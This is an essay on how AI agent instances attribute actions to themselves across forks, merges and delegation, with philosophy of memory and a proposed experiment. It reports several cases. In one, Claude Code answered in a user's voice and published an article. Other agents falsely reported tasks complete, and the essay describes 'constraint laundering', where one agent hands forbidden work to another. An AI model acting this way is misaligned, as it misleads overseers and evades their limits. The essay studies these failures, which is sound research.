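Someone who chose a site, hired a builder and paid the bills can say "I built a house" without lying, even if she never laid a brick. An orchestrator can say "I fixed it" in the same sense after a subagent has done the work.

This differs from giving "I" a wide reference, because the client's "I" refers to her alone and the verb covers what the builder did for her. "Build", "fix" and "publish" can cover what a person has others do, but "lay", "type" and "notice" generally can't. If only A saw a warning in the output and B says "I noticed a warning in the output", delegation doesn't make B's claim true, but it would be true if "I" referred to the whole system.

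Delegation therefore helps B only in the report case, where B wrote the task "Run migration 0042" and A carried it out. In the fork case, A had finished the migration before B existed, and in the merge case neither instance gave the other a task.

*SARC* (Besanson 2026) describes a design for controlling what agents do as they run. It distinguishes the planner of an act, the agent that selected the action, from its executor, the agent that issued the tool call. In the report, B is the planner and A the executor. If B had written only "Get the new address format working", and A had decided that this required a migration, A would have been both. B could still say "I got the address format working", much as someone who asked an architect for more space can say that she enlarged her house, but it would be misleading for B to say that it had decided on the migration.

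Besanson thinks this distinction can determine whether human oversight was effective under the European Union's AI Act. If a system condenses a subagent's output into "the agent decided X", nobody can tell whether the subagent was following an instruction or acting on its own initiative. The record "I fixed it" can omit the same information.

### What a wide "I" leaves out

Suppose the shop's instances all use "I" for the whole system. B's answer "I ran the migration" is then true in all three cases, and the owner replies, "Some addresses have lost their postcodes. Put it right."

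First, the owner may be asking an instance that isn't allowed to do so. Besanson proposes that an agent at the end of a chain of delegation should have only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. If p₀ is the person who started the work and p₁ to pₖ are the agents in order, the last agent's authority is

$$\mathrm{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \mathrm{authority}(p_i)$$

The symbol ∩ means that only the permissions they all share remain. If the owner and A may both read, change and delete orders, but B may only read and change them, then A may only read and change orders when it works for B. Adding another agent to the chain can narrow this authority but never widen it.

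An "I" that covers the whole system hides these limits. "I may delete orders" would be true because A has that permission, even though A is not allowed to use it for work that comes through B. Besanson also describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent passes work it is not allowed to do to an agent without that restriction. If both agents use the same "I", the system's account becomes "I am not allowed to do that, and I did it", and the owner can't see where the rule failed.

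Second, B may not have the details. In the fork, B knows everything A wrote before 14:10, but it wouldn't know if A discovered the missing postcodes at 14:20. In the merge, B has only a line about 18,204 rows. *The Artificial Self* makes the general point that an AI that identifies with its model can't be aware of everything it is doing at the same time.

Third, "I'll put it right" doesn't commit any particular instance to the work. Each might leave it to the others. Or A and B might both run a command that undoes the most recent migration. The first command would undo migration 0042, as the owner wanted, and the second would undo migration 0041, which was working.

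Arbel and colleagues describe the legal version of this problem in a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The records name one AI that approved a connection, but nobody can say whose AI it was, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

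One legal account divides the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each act to a human being who may have to answer for it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. On this account, relying on thin identity alone would be like having a legal system that allowed lawsuits against Wal-Mart over an employee's murderous rampage but no action against the employee.

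For thick identity, they propose grouping AI instances by their goals, regardless of what the instances say about themselves. A and B probably have much the same goals a few minutes after a fork, so this test might count them as one agent, and "I ran the migration" would then be true for the purposes of deterrence. But some goals are about who achieves them. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro himself won't be satisfied if a friend does it. If A and B each want to be the one who helps the owner, the test might count them as two.

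Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty with a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate, so an act could be traced to the company and its owners without anyone settling how many agents took part. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake would make the company lose money and computing power.

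Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, are more sceptical that punishment can work on AI agents. They describe an agent as a collection of parts, including the model, the prompt, the memory and the permissions to use tools, and changing any of these can alter how it behaves. Reputation works on people because the person who loses it is still there to care and behave better. An agent may not respond to such a loss, and its operator may have replaced much of it by then. They recommend rules that limit in advance what agents can do, rather than sanctions afterwards.

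The two proposals differ on whether something stable that can bear responsibility can emerge from changeable parts. Arbel and colleagues expect competition for resources to produce this at the level of the company. Even if they are right, the company would be responsible for the lost postcodes in the way the shop already is, and someone there would still have to find out which instance should run the repair.

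## Whether agents check that a record is theirs or assume it

To find the right instance, the shop's owner could ask each one, "Did you issue the command for migration 0042 yourself?" The answers are useful only if an instance checks whether a first-person record in its context is its own instead of assuming so. Philosophers disagree about whether people who remember an act need to identify who did it. Evans thinks they don't, Coliva and Wright think they take for granted that they did it themselves, and the sceptic thinks that anyone who relies on a record needs to know whose it is.

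An agent that simply says "I did it" fits all three views. Cases where an agent questions a record or gets its owner wrong are more informative. If an agent can accept that a record is accurate, ask whose it is and then answer wrongly, its claim "I did it" rests on an identification, at least when it asks.

### Messages from the wrong speaker

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors (Dwyer 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*). Claude found five typos, then wrote, as if it were Dwyer, that they were intentional and that Claude should publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude told him, "that was your message". On another occasion, it searched for cheap flights, asked whether to search again for the missing routes, and answered its own question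 in Dwyer's voice, with thanks and a promise that he would check them himself.

Someone did write that the typos were intentional, but Claude was wrong about who. This is a wrong-doer error in the opposite direction from B's, because Claude credited its own message to another person. "You wrote that" is not a self-ascription, so the immunity doesn't cover it. The case still shows that an agent can know what a message says and be wrong about whether it wrote it.

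Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, attributes the mix-ups to the harness, which he thinks labels some of the model's internal messages as the user's. That would explain Claude's confidence that the user wrote them. In an update, he reports that several readers doubted this because similar mix-ups had appeared in other interfaces and with other models. The mix-ups also seem to happen when a conversation nears the context limit.

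If Dwyer's first explanation is right, Claude read its context correctly and trusted a false label. The second explanation is that the label was correct and Claude ignored it. This is possible, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can depend more on style than on labels. A third possibility is that the model itself wrote the marker that opens a user's turn, and the harness let it through. The labelled text that the model received would show which of these happened, but a screenshot of the conversation may not.

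Agents also make the opposite mistake, attributing someone else's idea to themselves. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models tasks from six benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, such as a guess about which file contained a fault. The suggestions lowered scores by up to 46.7 percent. When repairing real software, the agents sometimes presented the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. A language model sorted these statements, so the result depends on how well it judged the wording.

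If a user suggests that the parser is at fault and an agent later says "My first idea was that the parser is at fault", the agent is right that someone had the idea but wrong about who. This mistake is much closer to B's than anything in Dwyer's accounts. But if the agent says "I suspect the parser", that could be true, because an agent can come to share a suspicion it has read.

### Records that an agent cannot place

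An agent can also be wrong about how a record reached it. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, built a system in which a second agent compacts the first agent's context. In a test, he set the limit so low that a single message triggered compaction. When he asked the first agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no. It described the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing the system had provided at the start of the conversation.

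This explanation was partly right, since another agent had written the summary and software had put it there. But the agent wrongly denied that the summary had replaced a longer history. That wasn't a mistake about who acted. The agent said that the briefing was there to provide continuity, which suggests that it correctly took the past in the summary to be its own.

Waites thinks the agent could not have noticed the compaction, because it would have had to remember a time before the summary, and compaction had erased that memory. When he added a line to its context giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly. This is one informal test of one agent, but B has the same difficulty after the merge. Nothing in B's summary indicates that it combines notes from two instances, and a single added line could supply that information.

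Another developer, who runs an assistant with an external memory, saw two failures on the same day. In the morning, a logging program recorded a refusal by the assistant that never happened. The assistant accepted the record as its own memory and added details to it. This was a no-act error, because there was no refusal to attribute to the wrong party.

That evening, the developer mentioned having finished a course. The assistant replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of previous conversations, although its context contained the developer's message about the course from six days before. Twenty hours later, the same assistant brought up its stored memories unprompted. The developer searched 88 logged calls that included stored memories and found one such denial, though the search could have missed others.

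The developer considered four explanations and couldn't decide between them:

- the model overlooked the memories, which came at the end of a long context
- it read them but didn't count them as its own remembering
- it repeated a stock sentence that assistants often produce
- it had some reason to hide what it knew

The denial was a mistake about whether the assistant had a record, so it is not an example of any of the three ways of being wrong about an act. The second explanation would support the sceptic, since the assistant would be reading its records without treating them as memories. But it had accepted a false record as a memory that morning, so it was at least not a consistent sceptic.

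No-act errors also occur without any false record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on agents, describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. According to the overview, people check whether a task is done out of habit, but designers have to build such checks into agents. B could use a check like this to confirm that the migration took place, but not to learn who ran it, unless the database also records which instance issued each command.

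### Words put into a model's mouth

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can distinguish their own words from words a researcher has put into their output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he gave Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He replaced the model's answer with a random word, and in the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

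A model could reach this answer by rereading the text and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey altered the model's hidden states for the sentence before the inserted word. If the word was "bread", he added a pattern of numbers associated with bread. The model was then less likely to call the word an accident. It sometimes claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

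Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether interference alone produced the effect. Neither this nor adding the right pattern after the inserted word worked, so the model seems to consult states that it computed before the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Such altered states don't arise in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would be fooled without interference.

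A model that accepts "bread" as its own word makes a wrong-doer error, because the researcher chose the word. Its story about how it came to think of bread is a no-act error, because no such train of thought took place.

G. and Lindsey later examined how an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, reaches this kind of verdict. They gave it an open-ended prompt, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The model tended to settle on a topic before writing its first word, and it stored this plan in its internal states for the prompt.

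G. and Lindsey then replaced those stored states with states from a different question, such as one about haggis. The model now reported that the start of its answer was not its own, although it had written the answer freely. This happened for all eight topics they tried, though not always at the same point of intervention. They also made the model miss real insertions. With inserted text, the model had given a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that the start wasn't its own. After they made the stored plan match the inserted text, that probability fell below 0.01 in four of five topics and to 0.16 in the other.

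G. and Lindsey could swap the states after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, and the swap still worked. So the model compared its answer with its plan when it had to give the verdict, not while writing. They also found that models continue their own text with more confidence than other models' text, but this came from a separate mechanism. They used simple prompts and don't know what happens when a model's own words alternate with tool outputs and files, as they do in an agent's context.

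Both experiments suggest that a model can check whether words are its own by comparing them with what it was about to say. This check can't reveal that the words were copied. In the fork, the copied text gives B the same states as A, so the command would fit B's plan as well as it fitted A's, and B would conclude the command was its own. In the merge, B has only a summary, so it has no earlier plan to compare the sentence with.

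Even an instance that noticed something odd might not know what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers add a concept to a model's internal states and test whether the model notices. Large open models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and they guessed common, concrete ones.

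### "Me" or "not me"

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models directly who had written earlier messages. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and for each model kept only those it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its earlier output had come from someone else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

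When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never disowned text it had written. Wang and colleagues average the share of inserted texts that a model disowns and the share of its own texts that it accepts, a measure called balanced accuracy. Opus 4.5 scored between 55 and 68 percent, where guessing gives 50. With the most helpful version of the question, it caught 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning.

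Models often returned to their usual preference without disowning the inserted text that argued against it. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28 percent of cases. It acted as if the reply were wrong but still attributed it to itself, as we might expect of someone who thinks he has changed his mind.

Models' answers about who wrote agents' transcripts depended heavily on clues that have little to do with authorship. Some models, notably Gemini models and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful coding work than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the test software had left hidden formatting marks in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the marks as a clue, and its answers changed considerably when Wang and colleagues removed them.

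In another test, the researchers replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models about them. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of original and replaced replies. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never objected to a replaced reply, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

These models mostly assume that text labelled as theirs is theirs, and some can check when asked. This fits Coliva and Wright's description of an assumption of identity that stays in the background until someone questions it. It is harder to reconcile with a version of Evans's view applied to agents, because a model that answers "not me" can accept that someone wrote a reply while denying that it was the writer. A defender of Evans could answer that the model treated its context as a document only because it was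 asked.

The kind of error depends on whether the model claims to have written the text or to have performed the action it describes. Suppose a researcher inserts "I ran the migration" into a model's record, along with invented tool output. If the model says it wrote the sentence, it commits a wrong-doer error, because the researcher wrote it. If it says it ran the migration, it commits a no-act error, because the command never ran. An answer of "me" could mean either claim.

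Models can also lose track of authorship within a single conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with a task adapted from the psychology of memory. In some trials the model repeated the second word of a pair it was given, and in others it received one word and supplied the second. It then had to say whether the second word came from itself or from outside.

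When the question came straight after the word, all six models recognised every word of their own. In a second experiment, they worked through a whole list before answering questions about it. Without feedback on their answers, they attributed 76 percent of the supplied words correctly but only 38 percent of their own. Ranjan and colleagues point out that people show a similar bias, since they often believe they read or heard a word that they only imagined.

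With two possible answers, 38 percent is worse than guessing. Most of the models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart and tended to answer "from outside", though Llama 3.3 70B did much better. Feedback brought both figures to about 57 percent. The models were small or medium-sized and the test used simple word pairs, so the results may not carry over to the agents that companies now use. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default setting, and a model can't look up a word that is no longer in its context.

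A model that says a supplied word was its own makes a wrong-doer error if it repeated the word correctly. But the models sometimes wrote a different word from the one they received. If a model received "pillow", wrote "blanket" and later said the word was its own, it would be right about the word it wrote. In their first experiment, Ranjan and colleagues found that these copying errors were the strongest predictor of wrong answers about the source. So some of the apparent mistakes about who produced a word came from confusion about what the word was.

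Models are even less reliable without a conversation to refer to. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models isolated texts and asked whether they had written them. Most scored below the 90 percent they would have got by always saying no, and they rarely said yes. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance. Earlier results were more favourable. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews studies in which some models recognised their own writing, and one in which researchers could make a model claim or deny having written a text by changing its internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds mixed evidence that models have special access to their own states, and concludes that any such access is limited.

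All this is about whether a text came from the model, and A and B run the same model. Wang and colleagues even left out turns by other Claude models when they tested Claude on agents' transcripts.

### One act, recorded in different ways

No published study seems to test directly for B's mistake by having an instance read about another instance's act and say whether it performed the act. *POIROT* (2026) tests a related ability, whether agents in a group can identify which of them caused a failure. Each agent votes privately, and the combined votes were more accurate than a single model's judgement in all nine configurations tested. But an agent could vote correctly and still describe another agent's work as its own.

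A direct test could use the shop's migration. An experimenter has an instance run migration 0042 on a practice database and keeps a log of which instance issued the command. The experimenter then gives an instance a record of the act and varies four features of it:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who ran the migration | The instance being asked; another instance of the same model; an instance of a different model |
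| Label on the record | The model's own earlier output; a message from subagent db-worker; an unsigned notes file |
| Wording | "I ran migration 0042"; "db-worker ran migration 0042"; "Migration 0042 was run" |
| Style | As first written; rewritten by another model |

This gives 54 combinations, each run 100 times, for a total of 5,400 runs per model. Every record also contains the tool's output, so the instance always has the same evidence that the migration took place.

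In half of the runs, the experimenter asks only "How did the migration go?" and counts how often the instance says it ran the migration. In the other half, the experimenter asks whether the instance issued the command itself and accepts "I can't tell" as an answer. Both questions are necessary because Wang and colleagues found that models rarely question a record unprompted. The second question has to mention the command because an instance might otherwise truthfully say "I ran it" about work it had delegated, or use "I" for the whole system.

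The harness gives each instance its identifier and access to the log. An instance counts as checking if it opens the log before answering, and otherwise as relying on the record. Other records should describe a migration that ran only in test mode or never ran. The experimenter can then count errors about what was done, or whether anything was done, separately from misidentifications of who acted.

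For copied contexts, part of the result is predictable. Suppose that an instance reading a certain text, without opening the log, says "I ran it" with probability p. If it did run the migration, it is right with probability p. If the harness copied exactly the same text from another instance, it is right with probability 1 − p. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{p + (1 - p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the same as guessing, whatever p is. A cautious instance makes fewer false claims than a confident one, but also fewer true ones. To do better, an instance needs information that differs between the two cases, such as its identifier and the log.

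The other features could show what an instance relies on. If it claims every act that the harness labels as its own output, even when the text names db-worker, its claim depends on the label, much as Coliva and Wright think a memory judgement depends on an identity. If it claims the migration when db-worker's message contains the word "I", it has misread another instance's testimony. If it claims the migration when an unsigned file contains only "Migration 0042 was run", that would support the suggestion by a defender of Evans that an agent may read every line about finished work as a record of its own. If it claims fewer acts after another model has rewritten the record, it is probably judging by style.

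An instance that never opens the log may or may not be assuming that it is the agent in the record. To apply Coliva's test, the experimenter could warn some instances that the harness sometimes copies contexts, without saying whether it copied theirs. If they withdraw "I ran it" or turn to the log, then by this test they were presupposing that identity. Wang and colleagues found that warnings made models disown more inserted text but also more of their own, so some instances that did run the migration would probably withdraw a true claim. Morgan would object that the test makes almost any judgement depend on an identity. The experimenter could therefore warn a second group only that tool outputs are sometimes wrong, which gives them reason to doubt that the migration worked but not that they ran it.

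## What an instance still knows when it learns that the act was not its own

An instance that withdraws "I ran it" after a warning may still believe that the migration took place. Shoemaker and Evans disagree about whether its record still entitles it to that belief, and the answer determines whether its mistake was a misidentification or an illusion. The warning must not itself reveal that the migration took place, so suppose the shop's owner tells B only, "You sent the database no commands today."

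### The skunk in the garden

Pryor (1999), in *Immunity to error through misidentification*, imagines smelling a skunk in his garden. He sees several animals there, none with white stripes, but he believes some skunks have no stripes. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides that the smallest animal is a skunk. There are several skunks in the garden, but that animal is not one of them. If someone corrects him, he can still tell from the smell that there is a skunk in the garden.

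A man who sees someone in a blue coat carrying a gun and mistakes him for Sam makes a different kind of error. He knows that a particular person is armed but is wrong about who that person is. Pryor calls this de re misidentification, from the Latin for "about the thing". In the garden, Pryor knows only that there is a skunk and is wrong about which animal it is. He has no particular skunk in mind that he could confuse with the small animal, so he calls this "which-object" misidentification, or wh-misidentification.

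The skunk case suggests a test for any judgement that a particular thing is F. The judgement is open to wh-misidentification if someone could lose the right to make it and still know, on the same grounds, that something is F. For judgements about past acts, the weaker claim is "someone did it". We can call this the fallback, and ask whether the judge still knows it after withdrawing "I did it".

Pryor thinks the knowledge that someone acted can survive in the case of memory. He calls memory a "package deal" that gives a person reason to believe both that someone performed an act and that he was the one who did. The person could lose the second reason and keep the first. This would help Shoemaker answer one of Evans's objections, that a patient with a transplanted memory usually can't think about the donor as a particular person and so can't confuse himself with the donor. In Pryor's skunk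 example, he mistakes another animal for the skunk he smells, even though he can't think about any particular skunk.

Coliva denies that wh-misidentification is a separate kind of error. She thinks the man in the garden relies on an identity, namely that this animal is the one responsible for the smell. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, answers that the man has no reason to think only one animal is responsible. McGlynn also defends an example of Crispin Wright's, in which a walker lost in a desert finds footprints about the size of his own and concludes that he is going round in circles, but the footprints are another person's. On McGlynn's account, the walker makes an inference to the best explanation, since nobody else is likely to be out there. An instance that takes an unsigned note for its own because it knows of no other writer reasons in much the same way.

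### Where the fallback gets its support

An example of Joel Smith's shows that the test needs a restriction. A man judges "I see a barn". Someone reliable then tells him that his visual impression comes from another person, who is seeing a barn at that moment. The man withdraws his judgement but can still say that someone sees a barn. The unrestricted test would count "I see a barn", and most other reports of one's own state of mind, as open to misidentification. But the man knows about the other person only from his informant. Smith therefore considers the condition, which McGlynn and Morgan both endorse, that the original grounds must support the fallback judgement without help from the correction.

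Smith doesn't think this condition saves Pryor's distinction. He argues that if one part of a person's grounds survives and another doesn't, the person must have relied on "a did it" and "I am a", which makes the error de re again. McGlynn replies that grounds can have two parts other than these. In the garden example, the smell is the part that survives, and it gives Pryor no belief about any particular animal.

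Pryor deals with the problem by counting only corrections that remove a person's reason for a judgement without adding evidence against it. If someone tells me that my eyes are unreliable today, I lose my reason to think that the wall is blue, but I gain no reason to think that it isn't. Pryor's example for memory is a patient who learns that some of his memories come from other people's lives and that none of his memories of being on a ship come from his own. Nobody tells him whether the ship memories came from someone else's.

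Morgan suspects that even this information adds something to the case for "someone was on a ship". He also thinks that if it shows memory to be open to misidentification, the same method would show this of every judgement that could be mistaken. We need only tell the person judging that the judgement has gone wrong, either because something else's being F led to it or in some more ordinary way, without saying which.

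Under Morgan's own, stricter test, grounds offer independent knowledge that someone did something only if a person could know it from those grounds alone, even if he didn't do it himself. The smell in the garden passes, but Morgan argues that a memory impression fails, because a patient who falls back on "someone was on a ship" is taking what Evans calls a "shot in the dark". Pryor agrees that the impression fails by itself, which is why his definition allows for a correction.

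Morgan's test relies on the principle that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from something false. McGlynn objects to this principle with an example of Ted Warfield's. A speaker counts 67 people in a room when there are 66, and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He seems to know this, although he inferred it from a wrong number. Morgan suspects that the speaker really relies on the true belief that there are about 67 people, but he doesn't expect this to convince everyone, and he now argues differently. He says there are several reasonable definitions of wh-misidentification, and any that applies to "I was on a ship" also applies to "I am in pain". A person whose false memories of voyages always came from other people's voyages would reliably detect that someone had been on a ship. In the same way, a person whose itches always came from other people's pains, and who mistook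 them for pains of his own, would reliably detect that someone was in pain.

McGlynn is also inclined to think that wh-misidentification does not strengthen Shoemaker's claim about human memory. Neither discusses text records, which can have parts that a memory impression lacks.

### Three records after the correction

In the fork, B's transcript includes A's sentences and the tool's output, which gives a count of 18,204 rows. Like the smell in the garden, the output doesn't mention who acted, so learning that B didn't act does not directly cast doubt on it. If the harness had also stamped it with the time 14:02, B would have a fairly detailed report of an event, whoever caused it. The output therefore seems to support "someone ran the migration" even without A's sentences.

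The comparison isn't perfect, because smell and sight are separate senses, while everything B has reached it in one transcript, and B has just learned that this transcript misled it about who acted. B might wonder whether the output is also false, especially since experimenters do insert invented text into models' records. But unless B has a particular reason to suspect this, a row count like 18,204 is easier to explain if the migration took place. Larry's impression of the church windows was detailed too, but on Evans's view every detail was part of an impression of Larry looking at them. The row count isn't part of any impression of B doing anything.

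Now suppose that the record contains only "I ran the migration". After B withdraws its claim to have run the migration, it can still reason that somebody wrote the sentence, that instances which write such sentences have usually done what they describe, and that the writer therefore probably ran the migration. B is then relying on testimony, so it has to trust the writer, as an orchestrator trusts a subagent, and read the sentence as someone else's report instead of its own memory. A person with a transplanted memory can't do this, because a memory impression has no writer.

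If B has misread the "I" in A's message, it can reread the message and learn that db-worker ran the migration, not just that someone did. Its mistake resembles the one about Sam because it concerned a particular instance that B already had information about. If a summary keeps only "ran migration 0042, 18,204 rows moved", without the name, B can still say that someone ran the migration, but not who.

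The fallback is weaker in the merge. The model that wrote the summary neither ran the migration nor changed the order form, so B has to trust both A's note and the summariser's reading of it. The row count appears only in the summariser's sentence, so it doesn't support the fallback independently, as the tool's own output does in the fork.

McGlynn's definition also covers mistakes about who acted that happen to produce a true claim. Suppose A wrote "I restarted the web server" in the shared file. B restarted the server too, half an hour later, and the summariser dropped B's entry as a duplicate. B reads the remaining entry and says "I restarted the web server". B's claim is true, but only by luck, because B bases it on the record of A's act. McGlynn compares such cases to the philosopher Edmund Gettier's, in which a person has a justified belief that is true by accident.

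### Results that nobody saved

Some false records leave no fallback. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a script that a developer ran in Claude Code in July 2026 to send queries to an outside service and save the replies to a file. The terminal showed successful replies to the first two queries, A1 and A2, but a time limit killed the script before it could save them. The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and included their results. A new session on a different version of the model, a separate chat assistant and the developer all treated them as confirmed. The file contained eleven attempts, all failures.

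Suppose the new session had said "I completed A1 and A2", meaning that it had saved their results. If it withdraws the "I", it is left with "someone saved the results of A1 and A2", which is also false. Nobody did what the summary describes, so there is nobody the session could have confused with itself. This is a "wrong act" error, because the record describes replies on a screen as results saved in a file.

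There may still be a narrower fallback, since the terminal output suggests that someone sent two queries and received replies. The earlier session sent them, so if the new one had said "I sent A1 and A2", it would have been right about the act and wrong about who performed it. Whether a record supports a fallback therefore depends on which act the instance claims.

The same distinction applies to the migration. If a time limit had killed the migration after it printed the row count but before the database made the change permanent, A's transcript would contain the same line. B could still know that someone "ran" the migration, in the sense of issuing the command, but not that the addresses had moved.

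The evidence comes from one killed script and three similar failures that the same developer saw within two days. In one of these, the model treated a lookup function as already applied to its data, although nobody had run it. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends that a summary keep a command's output together with its exit code, the number that shows whether the command ended normally. If the code indicates a failure, the software should check the saved files or mark the result as unconfirmed.

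### Evidence or illusion

A defender of Evans can deny that B's false claim is a counterexample to the immunity of memory-based judgements to misidentification. If B's record still supports "someone ran the migration" after B has withdrawn "I ran it", then B did misidentify who acted, but its judgement rested on evidence of the same kind as footprints or a photograph, and nobody claimed that judgements based on such evidence are immune. If the record doesn't support the weaker claim, then B never knew of any act by another instance, and its claim was an illusion about itself.

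Shoemaker's side can reply that the defender mustn't use the result of the test to decide what counts as memory. If a record stops being memory as soon as it supports the fallback, then no memory could ever fail the test, and the immunity is true by definition. So the defender needs another reason to say that B's record isn't memory. The sceptic's reason is that the record is text, but this applies to every agent's record, so agents' mistakes would count neither for nor against the immunity.

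The other half of the dilemma assumes that we can settle what a record supports without asking what its reader already knows. But the smell in the garden supports "there is a skunk" only for someone who knows what skunks smell like. Likewise, if an instance already knows that its harness often copies contexts, a transcript of work it didn't do could be good evidence that another instance did that work.

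Morgan considers a similar reply about a world where transplanted memories are common, so that a patient who guessed that his memory was someone else's would usually be right. Morgan answers that usually being right isn't enough for knowledge. If it were, a person whose itches nearly always came from other people's pains could know, by guessing, that someone was in pain, and even "I am in pain" would lose its immunity.

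This answer works against a lucky guesser, but an instance that has read a description of its harness isn't guessing. Morgan also allows for a patient who knows that his memories have this weakness, and he points out that we can imagine a person with the same awareness about his itches. This seems right as a claim about what is possible in principle, and it prevents Shoemaker's side from showing that memory is logically less secure than introspection. But it doesn't give agents the de facto immunity that people have, because engineers routinely copy contexts, whereas nobody's itches actually come from other people's pains.

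### Forty entries from four writers

How many false claims an instance makes depends largely on whether its records show who wrote them. Suppose four instances, including B, each write ten entries in a shared file. Every entry is in the first person and describes something its writer really did. If B takes all forty entries as its own, thirty of its forty claims are false. But if B says "someone did it" of each entry, all forty claims are true. B's mistakes are all about who acted, since the file is right about what was done.

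Now suppose that each entry carries the name of its writer and that 95 percent of the names are right, with the wrong ones spread evenly over the other three instances. On average, B finds its own name on 9.5 of its ten entries. Of the other thirty entries, 5 percent have the wrong name, which makes 1.5, and a third of these have B's. So the number of entries that B claims is

$$10 \times 0.95 + 30 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 9.5 + 0.5 = 10$$

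About half an entry among these ten is another instance's work, and B fails to claim about half an entry of its own.

The result depends on how the labels fail. If 5 percent of the entries lose their names and B treats any unnamed entry as its own, B claims all ten of its own entries and, on average, 1.5 that belong to others.

| Labels and B's policy | Entries B claims | False claims | Own entries B misses |
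|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, B claims everything | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| No labels, B claims nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 percent of labels wrong, spread evenly | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 percent of labels missing, B claims those entries | 11.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows grows with the number of writers. With a hundred instances and ten entries each, the instances other than B have written 990 entries. If wrong names are spread evenly, B still makes only 0.5 false claims on average, because each misnamed entry is equally likely to name any of the 99 instances that didn't write it. If B claims every unnamed entry, it makes about 49.5 false claims and ten true ones. So in a large system, an instance should not assume that an unsigned first-person entry is its own.

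### What a writer's label can do

Labels make B's claims more accurate by changing their basis. B now has to identify itself with the named writer, as with the record that named db-worker, and a mistake about this would be de re misidentification, like the one about Sam. Labels therefore give B an identification that B or an engineer can check, instead of the immunity that people have.

A harness could come closer to the human arrangement by sorting the entries and showing B only the ones B wrote, so that B never had to identify the writer. If the sorting never went wrong, B's claims would have de facto immunity. If the harness sorted by the 95 percent accurate names, B would still make about one false claim in twenty, and would have no name on the entry to check.

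Both methods require the harness to identify which instance it is dealing with. A fork copies a line such as "You are worker-3" to B along with the rest of A's context. B would then accept all of A's entries as its own, because their labels match the name it was given. The harness therefore has to give B a new name after the copy.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a log must contain before anyone can hold an agent system to account. In one example, an agent gives a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. They also prove that if checking a rule requires information that none of the relevant entries contains, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries there are. If every instance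 at the shop signs as "shop-agent", the log can't show whether A or B ran the migration.

Better logs seem practical. Nian and colleagues describe software that intercepts every tool call before it runs and records the tool, its arguments, the output and the time. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The software signs each record and includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so any later change is detectable. These entries don't depend on how an instance later describes its work. But a signature shows only that nobody has altered the entry, and it can't correct a name that was wrong or shared when the software wrote it.

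Nian and colleagues say that such traces identify the agent that carried out an action more reliably than the chain of people and agents who asked for it. Knowing which agent carried out the action is enough to check B's claim that it issued the command, but an owner who wants to know which instance decided on the migration needs the whole chain.

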